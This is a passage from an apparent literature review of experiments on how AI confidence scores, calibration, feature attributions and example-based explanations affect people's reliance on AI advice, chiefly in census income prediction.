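The AI thus wins most disagreements in any group of cases where it is more accurate than the person. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements, and is no more likely to switch when the AI is right than when it is wrong, their final accuracy is:

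*h* + *s* × (*a* − *h*)

This explains how people can follow the AI much more selectively and gain very little. In the invented example below, the AI is calibrated. As in 2020, the cases are spread evenly over five confidence bands and the person's unaided accuracy averages 65%. With flat switching, the person adopts the AI's answer in half of all disagreements. With calibrated switching, that share rises by 10 percentage points per band, from 30% in the lowest to 70% in the highest.

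| AI's confidence | AI right | Person right alone | Final accuracy, flat switching | Final accuracy, calibrated switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 52% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 58% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 72% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 78% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 70.0% | 70.7% |

Trust calibration goes from none to strong, but accuracy rises by only 0.7 points. The 2020 experiment was far too small to detect that difference. Switching more often in every band would help more than switching selectively. Someone who always took the AI's answer would score 75% with no trust calibration.

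The gain in accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the cases were in the top band and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, calibrated switching would gain 1.7 points instead of 0.7. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which their AI was unsure. The AI was right on 88% of the census cases that Marusich and colleagues chose. Their cases probably included more confident predictions, where following the AI more often improves accuracy most. This and their larger groups may help explain why they found a gain in accuracy and Zhang and colleagues did not.

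### When people can do better than the AI

The formula also implies a limit on what a confidence score can achieve by itself. If the AI is more accurate than the person in every confidence band, and the person cannot tell which of its answers within a band are wrong, the best policy is always to follow it. Showing confidence can then raise people's accuracy towards the AI's but not above it. To do better than the AI, people need another way to recognise its mistakes, or a group of cases on which they are more accurate than it is.

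How much a person could gain depends on their error boundary, the line between the cases they tend to get right and those they tend to get wrong. If it overlaps heavily with the AI's, the person can correct few of the AI's mistakes. The table shows three possibilities for 100 cases in which the AI gets 75 right and the person 65.

| How their errors overlap | Disagreements | AI right in these | Best possible score |
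|---|---|---|---|
| The person misses every case the AI misses | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| Errors are independent | 43 | 26 | 91 |
| They never miss the same case | 60 | 35 | 100 |

The last column shows the score of someone who picks the right side in every disagreement. A person who always follows the AI scores 75 in all three rows. Income prediction is probably closer to the first row than the second, because the participant and the AI both tend to be wrong about someone whose income is unusual for their profile.

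In the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues, two of the 150 people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI, as were seven of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 34 of 600 people were more accurate than the AI. The researchers think people rarely did better than the AI because both had the same information.

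The confidence group in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues is an exception. It averaged 82.5%, while the AI was right on 80% of the cases. Participants without an AI scored 78%, so always following the AI would have gained them only 2 points. To score above 80%, the confidence group must have rejected the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones.

Even without a confidence score, participants could apparently to some extent tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw only the AI's answer followed it about 93% of the time when it was right, but only 63% of the time when it was wrong and the AI's confidence was low. Something in the low-confidence profiles evidently made the AI's answer look doubtful. Confidence scores made people more willing to reject these wrong answers and less willing to reject most of the correct ones.

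The confidence group scored only slightly higher than the AI. With about 55 people in the group, the 95% interval for its average runs from roughly 80% to 85%. This interval accounts for differences between participants but not for the choice of cases. Everyone saw the same eight errors, and with eight different ones the group might have scored below the AI.

### Evidence from other tasks

Research on other tasks also shows that people working with an AI that is better than they are find it hard to outperform the AI alone. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues compared each combination of people and AI with whichever did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, but outperformed the people by an average of 0.46 when they were better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

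Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they identified birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. If people had chosen between their own answers and the AI's without regard to which was right, their accuracy on the bird task would have been between 73% and 81%, so they must have been able to tell many of the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

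The meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations or displayed confidence. It also reports the averages behind these comparisons in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean that the combination did better.

| Experiments' display | Results | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without confidence | 269 | +0.66 | −0.29 |
| With confidence | 101 | +0.59 | −0.12 |
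| Without explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| With explanation | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |

When experimenters showed the AI's confidence, people and the AI together came closer to the performance of whichever was better alone, but gained slightly less over people alone. Both can be true because the rows compare different experiments. For example, if researchers tended to show confidence in tasks where people and the AI were closer in ability, the AI would have less to add, and the combination would have a smaller gap to close.

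The figures are also imprecise. Relative to the better of the two, experiments that showed confidence did 0.17 standard deviations better than those that didn't, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.1 to +0.45. That interval includes the gain of 0.27 that Marusich and colleagues found in a randomised comparison, so the pooled result doesn't contradict theirs. It is weaker evidence than theirs about the effect of adding a confidence score to a given system.

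Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to how people and AI divide the work. In one image classification experiment, a model estimated how well a person would classify each image. It classified the images on which it was more confident than it expected the person to be and gave the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. This approach uses the differences between the person's and the AI's error boundaries without asking the person to judge when the AI is wrong. However, only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person and the AI was not significant.

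Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the data. From 420 papers, they estimate that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI's performance alone, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the two did better alone. The overall pattern is similar to that of 2024, though the two analyses share almost no studies.

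This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone (p = .002). This is weak evidence about attribution bars on the census task, because the analysis excluded simple predictive models, and a generative AI's explanation may contain facts or arguments that the person had not considered. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe their comparisons of this kind as exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in ways that made the AI more helpful.

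## Errors made with high confidence, and people's confidence in themselves

In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence scores followed about 94% of the errors it made with high confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors like these, and an overconfident one makes more. To decide whether to believe the AI or themselves, people also need to compare its chance of being right with their own.

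The main experiments on people's confidence in themselves use income prediction, but most experiments with badly calibrated confidence scores use other tasks, such as recognising cities or solving puzzles.

### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants guessed, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. They did ten practice cases and 30 test cases, and never learned which answers were correct. People without an AI got 65% right. The AI got 70% right in each of three groups of 42 participants, but its confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual scores were within 15 points of the group's average.

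After the practice cases, the researchers explained what overconfident and underconfident mean and asked participants to classify their AI. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident one answered correctly. Most people in both groups thought the scores were accurate. They had little evidence to judge by, since they could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses.

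In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new people before the practice cases whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. The table shows people's switch percentages in both experiments and how much more accurate their final answers were than their first guesses.

| AI's average confidence | Switch percentage, not told | Accuracy gain, not told | Switch percentage, told | Accuracy gain, told |
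|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 | 46% | 8.0 |

In the first experiment, people gained significantly less from either badly calibrated AI than from the calibrated one (p = .018 for both). Scores that were too low made people pass up correct advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 17% of the cases where it was right, compared with 27% for people who saw accurate scores. In most of the remaining cases, they had already given that answer. People who saw scores that were too high switched more often overall, but their rate of switching to correct answers was also 27%, so almost all the additional switches were to wrong answers.

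If about 65% of first guesses were right, then about 77% of final answers were right among people with accurate scores, well above the AI's 70%. These people must have been fairly good at choosing which advice to take. With the overconfident AI, about 72% of final answers were right, so the exaggerated scores seem to have made people much worse at this.

"Accurate" here means only that the average score matched the AI's overall accuracy. An AI that was right 70% of the time would have qualified by giving every answer a score of 70%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of raising or lowering all the scores, but not the effect of scores that are right on average and wrong at particular levels.

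### Why a warning did not help

The warning changed what people believed, though about a quarter of those with a badly calibrated AI still misclassified it after the researchers told them the answer. People with the overconfident AI also switched to its answers much less often. But they rejected more of both its correct and its wrong advice, and their accuracy gain was about the same as without the warning (p = .62).

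People who used the overconfident or underconfident AI rated its predictions as less trustworthy than people who used the calibrated AI did, although all three AIs were equally accurate. They apparently took errors in the scores as a sign of errors in the predictions. A rational person would have adjusted the scores instead. If an AI's scores are 10 points too high, a score of 80% means a 70% chance of being right, which is still better than the 65% that people managed alone. A person who learns that an AI is underconfident should follow it more.

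The wording may have contributed to this, because the researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so anyone who took the example literally would have discounted the advice too heavily. The before-and-after comparison also involves two separately recruited groups. Within the second experiment, where assignment was random, people shown badly calibrated scores still gained significantly less than people shown accurate ones.

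### Confident errors on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People in a pilot got only about 26% right. A simulated AI then suggested an answer to each puzzle, which was correct for ten of them, and described its confidence as high, medium or low. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was what the researchers call well calibrated, and by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated.

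The terms "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" have an unusual meaning in the experiment. A puzzle counted as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven puzzles). But calibration is a property of many predictions together, so this definition would count even a perfectly calibrated model's occasional confident errors as miscalibrated. The result shows how far a confidence label can lead people towards or away from the right answer on a particular case. It does not show that people do better with a calibrated model than with a miscalibrated one, because everyone in the experiment used the same AI.

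The published odds convert into the following percentages.

| AI's answer | Confidence label | Whose decisions | Share who finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | People who were wrong at first | 35% |
| Right | Low | People who were wrong at first | 86% |
| Wrong | High | People who were right at first | 32% |
| Wrong | Low | People who were right at first | 12% |

When a wrong answer was labeled high-confidence, about a third of the people who had solved the puzzle gave up their correct answer. A low-confidence label had a larger effect, making most people ignore a correct solution they had not found themselves. On puzzles this hard, an adviser who was right only a third of the time would still have been right more often than the average person.

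Participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles than on the others, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale (p = .002). The confidence label had a larger effect, with ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so a difference in difficulty between the set of eight puzzles and the set of seven could explain part of the result.

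### When exaggerated confidence helps

If people ignore good advice, a higher confidence score might persuade them to take it. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea on four tasks. In one, participants judged a person's income level from census data such as their state, age and education. The others involved paintings, city photographs and sarcastic comments. The "AI" was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

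The researchers first recorded how people responded to this advice and trained a small neural network to predict their responses. They then used the network to find the distortion of the scores that should make people's final answers best. If *A* is the log-odds of the true confidence in the AI's answer, the displayed confidence is:

1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

This is the curve used in Platt scaling, but here it moves scores away from their calibrated values. With α = 1 and β = 0, the scores don't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, a true confidence of 50% appears as 73%, 70% as 86%, and 90% as 96%. The recommended answer stays the same.

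The paper's appendix gives a simple example of why this could help. Suppose a person follows advice only if its confidence is more than 10 points above their own. On one type of case, they are right 70% of the time and know it, and the AI is right 75% of the time. If the display shows an accurate score of 75%, they always keep their own answer and get 70% right. If it shows 81%, they always follow the AI and get 75% right, because the exaggeration makes up for their bias. But if the AI is right only 65% of the time, the same 81% display lowers their accuracy by 5 points.

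Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated scores. They repeated the painting and city tasks with people in the United Kingdom. In the combined data, exaggerating the scores significantly improved people's final accuracy (p = .009). The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time.

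One would expect this pattern if exaggeration simply makes people follow advice more. If they are no more selective than before, the benefit of switching to the AI's answer more often depends on how much more accurate the AI is than the person, which was 26 points for paintings and 8 for income. Switching in an extra 20% of disagreements would then improve people's accuracy by about 5 points on paintings and 1.6 on income. The researchers' simulation predicted a gain of 1.9 points for advice that is right 79% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not establish such a small effect on the income task alone, and the paper gives the result for that task only in a chart.

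Another test, on paintings, also suggests that most of the gain came from persuasion. One group saw the same high confidence score for every answer, so they could not tell from the scores which answers were doubtful. Their final accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 82.7% for people who saw exaggerated but varying scores and 79.2% for people who saw the original scores.

The difference in accuracy between people and the AI also helps explain why Li and colleagues found harm when this experiment did not. Both teams used city photographs, but the AI was 17 points more accurate than people in this experiment and only 5 points more accurate in Li and colleagues'. Their participants were already choosing well between their own answers and the AI's, so following it more could help them only a little and could make them less selective about when to follow it.

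Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their display can mislead people and do not recommend it for practical use. Its benefit also depends on people not noticing the exaggeration. Their participants got no feedback on individual answers, but someone who used such an AI for months might notice that answers it scored at 95% were often wrong. The response to the warning in the 2024 experiment suggests that people might then reject good advice too. Fregosi and colleagues add that exaggeration may be a useful nudge in simple settings but is risky where mistakes are serious.

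### The AI's chance of being right and one's own

A person who disagrees with a calibrated AI should compare its confidence score with their own chance of being right. Many designers instead treat a score above some threshold, such as 70%, as a reason to follow the AI, and a lower one as a reason for doubt. The table shows three disagreements on a task with two possible answers, assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent.

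| AI's chance of being right | Person's chance | How often the AI is right when they disagree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 55% | Follow the AI |
| 80% | 70% | 63% | Follow the AI |
| 80% | 90% | 31% | Keep own answer |

The threshold gives the wrong advice in the first and last rows. But to apply the comparison, people need to know their own chance of being right on each case. In a small preliminary study of income prediction, Ma and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy. For their 2023 experiment, they therefore estimated each person's chance of being right from how that person made decisions.

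### Estimating a person's chance

Participants first judged the incomes of 20 people from the Adult data without an AI. Software fitted a decision tree to their answers and turned it into if-then rules, such as one predicting a high income for a person with a certain education and occupation. Participants then edited the rules to match how they thought they had decided.

For a new case, the software found the ten most similar records in the AI's training data, where the true incomes are known. It used the rules to predict what the participant would have answered for each record, and checked these predicted answers against the true incomes. The estimated chance of being right is:

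(1/10) × Σ [*wᵢ* × *cᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*) × 50%], with *wᵢ* = 2 / (2 + *dᵢ*)

Here *cᵢ* is 1 if the predicted answer for record *i* is correct and 0 if not, and *dᵢ* measures how different the record is from the new case. A very similar record counts almost fully, while a very different one is treated as having close to a 50% chance of being correct. For example, if the rules give the right answer for eight of the ten records and all ten have a distance of 2, every weight is one half and the estimate is 65%.

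In a test with 30 people, the edited rules correctly predicted 81% of their answers to 20 new cases, compared with 77.5% before editing, so people's corrections added little. People with a higher average estimated chance of being right also tended to be more accurate (r = .48). In cases where only the person or only the AI was right, comparing their estimated chances of being right identified the correct one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a 70% threshold on the AI's confidence.

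### Three ways to use the estimate

The main experiment had 289 participants in five groups. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 test cases. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answer and confidence. The other three groups used the estimates in different ways:

- The direct display put the person's estimated chance beside the AI's, with a sentence on which was higher.
- The adaptive workflow asked for the person's answer first if their chance was higher, and otherwise showed the AI's answer from the start.
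- The adaptive recommendation hid the AI's answer if the person's chance was higher, and showed only a LIME explanation.

| Group | Average final accuracy | Compared with AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% | |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% | |
| Direct display | 75.8% | p = .078 |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% | p = .027 |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% | p = .078 |

People who saw the AI's confidence did no better than people who worked alone. They followed the AI more when it was right, but also when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that was identical except for lacking the score, so it cannot show whether the score helped or harmed. It does show that an AI with a calibrated score can fail to improve people's decisions when they are already slightly more accurate than the AI.

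All three uses of the estimate raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, mainly because participants followed fewer of the AI's errors. The estimates may not account for all of this improvement, since people rely less on an AI when asked to answer first, and they cannot copy a wrong answer that the software hides. A group that answered first on randomly chosen cases would have separated these effects from the value of the comparison. Hiding the answer also made participants do worse than the other two groups on cases where their estimated chance of being right was higher than the AI's but the AI was right.

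The direct display best isolates the effect of telling people their own chance of being right, because it changed only the information they saw. The 95% interval for its benefit over showing AI confidence is about 1 to 7 points, without correction for multiple comparisons. Participants' comments suggest that many did not use the display as intended. About a third described following whichever chance was higher, but a quarter said they ignored the numbers, and nearly a quarter doubted that software could estimate their ability.

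Ma and colleagues also looked separately at errors that the AI made with more than 70% confidence. People with the direct display (p = .005) or the adaptive workflow (p = .022) did significantly better on these than people who saw only the AI's confidence. This result is encouraging because confidence scores are most misleading in such cases. However, only two of the 20 cases were of this kind, so the result may depend on something particular about those two profiles.

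### Correcting people's self-confidence

Researchers can also try to make people better at judging their own chances of being right, instead of estimating those chances for them. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three experiments with the Adult data. In the first, 94 people answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer with or without its confidence, and then gave a final answer. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to accuracy or to how well people's self-confidence matched their accuracy. People who saw it made fewer errors when the AI was wrong, but more when it was right.

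The second experiment had 241 participants and no AI. It compared a control group with three methods of correcting self-confidence:

- Thinking of the opposite, in which people named attributes that pointed to the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong, before rating their confidence.
- Betting, in which people could stake up to ten coins on each answer from an account worth a dollar.
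- Feedback, in which people did 20 additional cases, learned after each whether they had been right and suitably confident, and then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

Feedback and thinking of the opposite both brought people's self-confidence significantly closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. All three methods also made people more accurate than the control group. Thinking of the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and thinking-of-the-opposite groups did, even though those two groups' self-confidence had moved closer to their accuracy.

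The third experiment tested only feedback. In it, 117 people worked with an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases and always showed its confidence. People who had received feedback were more likely to follow the rule of siding with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were also more accurate, and they underrelied on the AI less. Overreliance did not change significantly.

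Most of the feedback group's improvement seems to have been in their first guesses, so it is weak evidence that better self-confidence leads to better use of the AI. Those guesses were already 78% right, above the AI's 75%, and the group's final answers were not significantly better. The group had done 20 more cases with the correct answers, while the control group had only a few demonstration cases, so the feedback group may simply have learned more about incomes in the data.

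The underreliance measure does not rule this out. It counts wrong final answers where the AI was right, so it falls whenever people's first guesses improve, even if they ignore the AI. Ma, Shi and colleagues also measured accuracy on cases where people and the AI initially disagreed, which depends less on how good the first guesses are, and found no significant difference between the groups.

Feedback also made people do worse on cases where the AI's confidence was misleading. If the selection matched the first experiment's, there were seven such cases: one wrong answer with high confidence and six right answers with low confidence. Someone who sides with whoever is more confident will tend to reject those six right answers. The rule is still sensible, because the AI's confidence was a good guide in the other 13 cases. But it protects people from the AI's confident errors only if they are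 even more confident, and with good reason.

### How the AI's confidence changes people's own

The comparison also assumes that seeing the AI's score does not change a person's self-confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *As Confidence Aligns* with 270 people and the Adult data. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each of their own answers. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

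In the middle stage, people rated their own confidence before they saw the AI's score for that case, so they could not copy it, but their average self-confidence still moved towards 80.4%. The average gap between a person's self-confidence and the AI's confidence shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was present (p < .001). In the last stage, when people no longer had the AI, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start (p < .001).

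The shift clearly persisted among participants who received no feedback. The other half learned after each case whether they had been right. Their self-confidence also moved towards the AI's in the middle stage, but by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start (p = .092). The AI's role (advising people, sharing the decision with them or deciding while they watched) made no significant difference.

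People's confidence shifted towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not change between the stages. They were right only 64% of the time without help. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Only 25 were more confident than the AI, and they became better calibrated if their confidence moved towards the AI's.

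The experiment had no group that did all three stages without seeing an AI's confidence. Most people began less confident than the AI, so if practice alone makes people surer of themselves, it would also have moved their self-confidence toward the AI's. Li and colleagues note that some people who began above 80.4% became less confident, which practice would not explain, although a few such changes could happen by chance. They acknowledge that other causes of rising confidence may have contributed.

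If the effect is real, displaying the AI's confidence can lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose a person who is right 64% of the time has worked with a confident AI and now feels 75% sure. When the AI disagrees and shows a confidence score of 70%, they will keep their own answer, although the AI is more likely to be right. Among the 90 people whom the AI advised, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its correct advice (r = .34), and their final answers were less accurate (r = −.22). These correlations only weakly support the idea, because people who are bad at the task will tend to be both less accurate and more overconfident, regardless of how the AI's score affects them.

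## Why attributions may leave reliance unchanged, and displays that combine reasons with confidence

Anyone who adds up the bars in a SHAP display can work out how confident the model is. Attributions could therefore help people decide when to overrule an AI, yet no experiment on income prediction has clearly shown that ordinary attributions do so. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues suggested several possible causes, which they did not test:

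- People without machine learning training may not think of adding up the bars.
- People may check only whether the main reasons are sensible, and the same sensible reasons appear whether the model is sure or unsure.
- The chart may overload people, or they may ignore it.
- The model's reasoning may have no obvious flaw for people to notice.

Relatedly, people may know too little about incomes to recognise a flaw. Zhang and colleagues also wondered whether the attribution method faithfully reflects the model's certainty. This is unlikely to be the main problem with SHAP, since its contributions add up to the model's output.

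Li and Yin changed people's answers by altering the attribution bars, so people do respond to attributions in some way. Any explanation must therefore account for why they respond without becoming more selective about when they rely on the AI.

### People thinking aloud

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with an AI. Half used 2018 census data to predict whether people's incomes were above or below $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. After five practice cases, participants judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the AI's answer. For eight of these, they also saw LIME attributions. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar cases in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right on only ten of the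 16 cases.

On the income task, people were right 61% of the time when working alone, 61% with attributions and 71% with examples. Only 13 people did this task, and the gain from examples over working alone was not quite significant (p = .07).

Average accuracy did not change with attributions because two opposite changes offset each other. When the AI was right, people's accuracy rose from 74% alone to 86% with attributions. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36% to 18%. Chen and colleagues conclude that attributions increased overreliance, but nobody saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the answer itself may have caused the change. The comparison between attributions and examples is fairer because the same people used both in random order.

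Participants gave three kinds of reason for overruling the AI. Some already had a strong view. For example, one person knew something about truck drivers' pay and decided to ignore the AI's prediction for a driver. Others objected to a reason in the explanation, and others saw a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

### Adding up the bars

For attributions, the sign of unreliability was that the positive and negative bars nearly balanced. Chen and colleagues counted a case as balanced if the difference between the two totals was among the smallest quarter. For examples, the sign was that the AI had been wrong about the similar people. Their counts for the income task give these percentages:

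| What the explanation showed | Decisions | AI wrong | People followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars clearly favoured one answer | 71 | 27% | 83% |
| Bars nearly balanced | 33 | 61% | 88% |
| AI right about both similar people | 66 | 26% | 95% |
| AI right about one of them | 25 | 36% | 72% |
| AI wrong about both | 13 | 100% | 15% |

The AI was wrong more than twice as often when the bars nearly balanced, so the attributions contained a useful warning. People followed the AI about as often with this warning as without it, and only a few mentioned the balance of the bars. A lack of training can't be the only reason people fail to add up the bars, because 73% of the participants in the whole study either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

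The counts are weaker evidence about switching. People agreed with the AI more often in the balanced cases even before they saw its answer. When they had disagreed, they switched to its answer in 3 of 6 balanced cases and 17 of 25 others, but there are too few cases to compare these rates.

The warning in the examples was much easier to see. When the AI had been wrong about both similar people, participants overruled it in 11 of 13 cases. This display is much like the one Behzad and colleagues used, which showed the AI's accuracy on similar people, but it covers only two people. Unlike attribution bars, it also shows two true incomes. The AI was wrong in all 13 of these cases, but two examples are unlikely to be such a reliable warning in general, especially with a normal mix of right and wrong predictions.

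Chen and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment in which examples did not improve decisions. Its experimenters had chosen only examples that the AI got right, so participants could not have seen this warning. The contrast suggests that seeing the AI's mistakes, rather than seeing examples as such, improved decisions in the study by Chen and colleagues.

If people went wrong only because they didn't add up the bars, showing them the total should solve the problem. In Kornowicz's experiment, which tests this only roughly, people who saw SHAP values with the AI's probability did no better on average than people who saw only SHAP values. The scores are too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from the total, but there is no sign of a large one.

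### Checking whether the reasons are plausible

Zhang and colleagues show attribution charts for two low-confidence predictions. In both, marital status is the main reason for predicting a high income. That reason is sensible, but it would also appear in many confident predictions. The invented pair of cases likewise had the same top bar but confidence scores of 90% and 54%.

The thinking-aloud study gives some direct evidence that people judge attributions this way. Eight times, participants who saw attributions gave up a correct income prediction for the AI's wrong one. In three of these cases, the participant found the explanation agreeable but had considered only some of the attributes. Students in the experiment by Weerts and colleagues also wrote that they took a plausible chart as a sign that the prediction was correct.

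Looking for implausible reasons can lead people to reject a correct prediction. In four income cases, participants were right at first and the AI agreed with them, but they switched to the wrong answer after seeing the attributions. Chen and colleagues report that people in this situation, across both tasks, mainly objected to details such as the exact size of a contribution. One participant thought occupation should have counted for more. The researchers suggest that people often have a view about which attributes matter, and perhaps which matters more, but can't say how large each contribution should be. When shown a chart of exact contributions, people may therefore judge the sizes without knowing what they should be.

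### Whether people ignore the chart or find it too much

If people ignored attributions, they would learn little from them about how the model works. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) tested this with 112 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the Adult data. The study raised the income threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation and showed the same kinds of attributes as Zhang and colleagues. Participants did 12 practice cases with feedback and then 16 test cases without it. Each time, they gave a first guess and rated their own confidence before they saw the AI's answer.

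The first of the four groups saw only the AI's answer, and the second also saw its confidence score. The third saw both, plus the model's recall for each answer, which is the share of people in that category whom the model correctly places there. The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the current case and one for the model's average behaviour.

Everyone then took a test about the model. When asked which attribute had most influenced a particular prediction, 64% of the SHAP group answered correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did. Random guessing among the eight options would have given those 84 people about ten correct answers, so most of them must have had the same kind of wrong intuition. The SHAP group was also better than the answer-only group at identifying which change to a person's profile would reverse the prediction, and at predicting the model's answers.

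These people had clearly read the charts and learned from them. However, Papantonis and Belle excluded anyone in the SHAP group who failed a short quiz on reading the charts, which probably made that group more attentive than the others. Kornowicz's participants also spent longer on each case when they saw SHAP values, so they were not ignoring them.

Overload is harder to rule out, because a chart that people can read may still hinder their decisions. If overload were serious, though, the groups with more information should have made worse decisions.

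| What participants saw | First guess right | Final answer right | Switch percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 70.5% | 77.9% | 50% |
| Answer and confidence score | 74.1% | 78.5% | 37% |
| Answer, confidence and recall | 77.6% | 79.9% | 45% |
| All of these and SHAP charts | 76.7% | 78.3% | 34% |

Final accuracy was almost the same in all four groups. Each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the charts could have modestly lowered or raised accuracy.

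In cases where people and the model both tended to be confident, the SHAP group's final answers were 5.4 percentage points less accurate than their first guesses, a significant fall. Papantonis and Belle suggest overload or overreliance as possible reasons. But the charts are unlikely to be the cause, because the group with recall and no charts had the same 5.4-point fall, though it was just short of significance.

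### Understanding the model without spotting its errors

The last part of the test asked participants whether particular predictions were correct, and the SHAP group did no better than the answer-only group. The estimated difference was −0.04 correct answers out of two, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.4. People learned from the charts which attributes the model used and how it would respond to changes, but this knowledge did not noticeably help them recognise its mistakes, although two questions are a very short test.

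To find a mistake by reading the model's reasons, a person needs to judge how those attributes relate to income better than the model does, and many people can't. In the other five of the eight cases where participants in the thinking-aloud study gave up a correct income prediction, they said their own sense of the answer was weak and deferred to the AI. The attributions also almost never revealed an error that people had not already suspected. When both a participant's first answer and the AI's were wrong, Chen and colleagues found that participants reached the right answer in only 1 of 25 cases with attributions, compared with 6 of 21 with examples.

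Chen and colleagues looked separately at the five participants who were least accurate alone. These participants' accuracy rose from 44% to 53% with examples, which fits the idea that people with little knowledge need a direct sign that the AI is unreliable. This is weak evidence, because people chosen for low scores tend to do better on a second attempt anyway.

Even an expert may find nothing wrong with the reasons for an incorrect prediction. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which explanations showed that an image model had mistaken a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Anyone can recognise that as a bad reason. Being a married executive is a good reason to predict a high income, but the prediction will still be wrong for any married executive who earns less. If most of the model's errors are of this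 kind, people can't find them by judging the reasons.

Results from other tasks also suggest that explanations help when readers can check them. In the experiment with staged help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people had to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles, and explanations raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

The same paper reports an experiment with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer and 47% for people who saw its probabilities. They also found the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong, in 47.5% of cases compared with 27.5%. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but can't tell from an income profile whether a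 contribution of 0.7 for occupation is right. But each group had only 20 people, and the LSAT and income tasks also differed in other ways.

### Adding attributions to a confidence score

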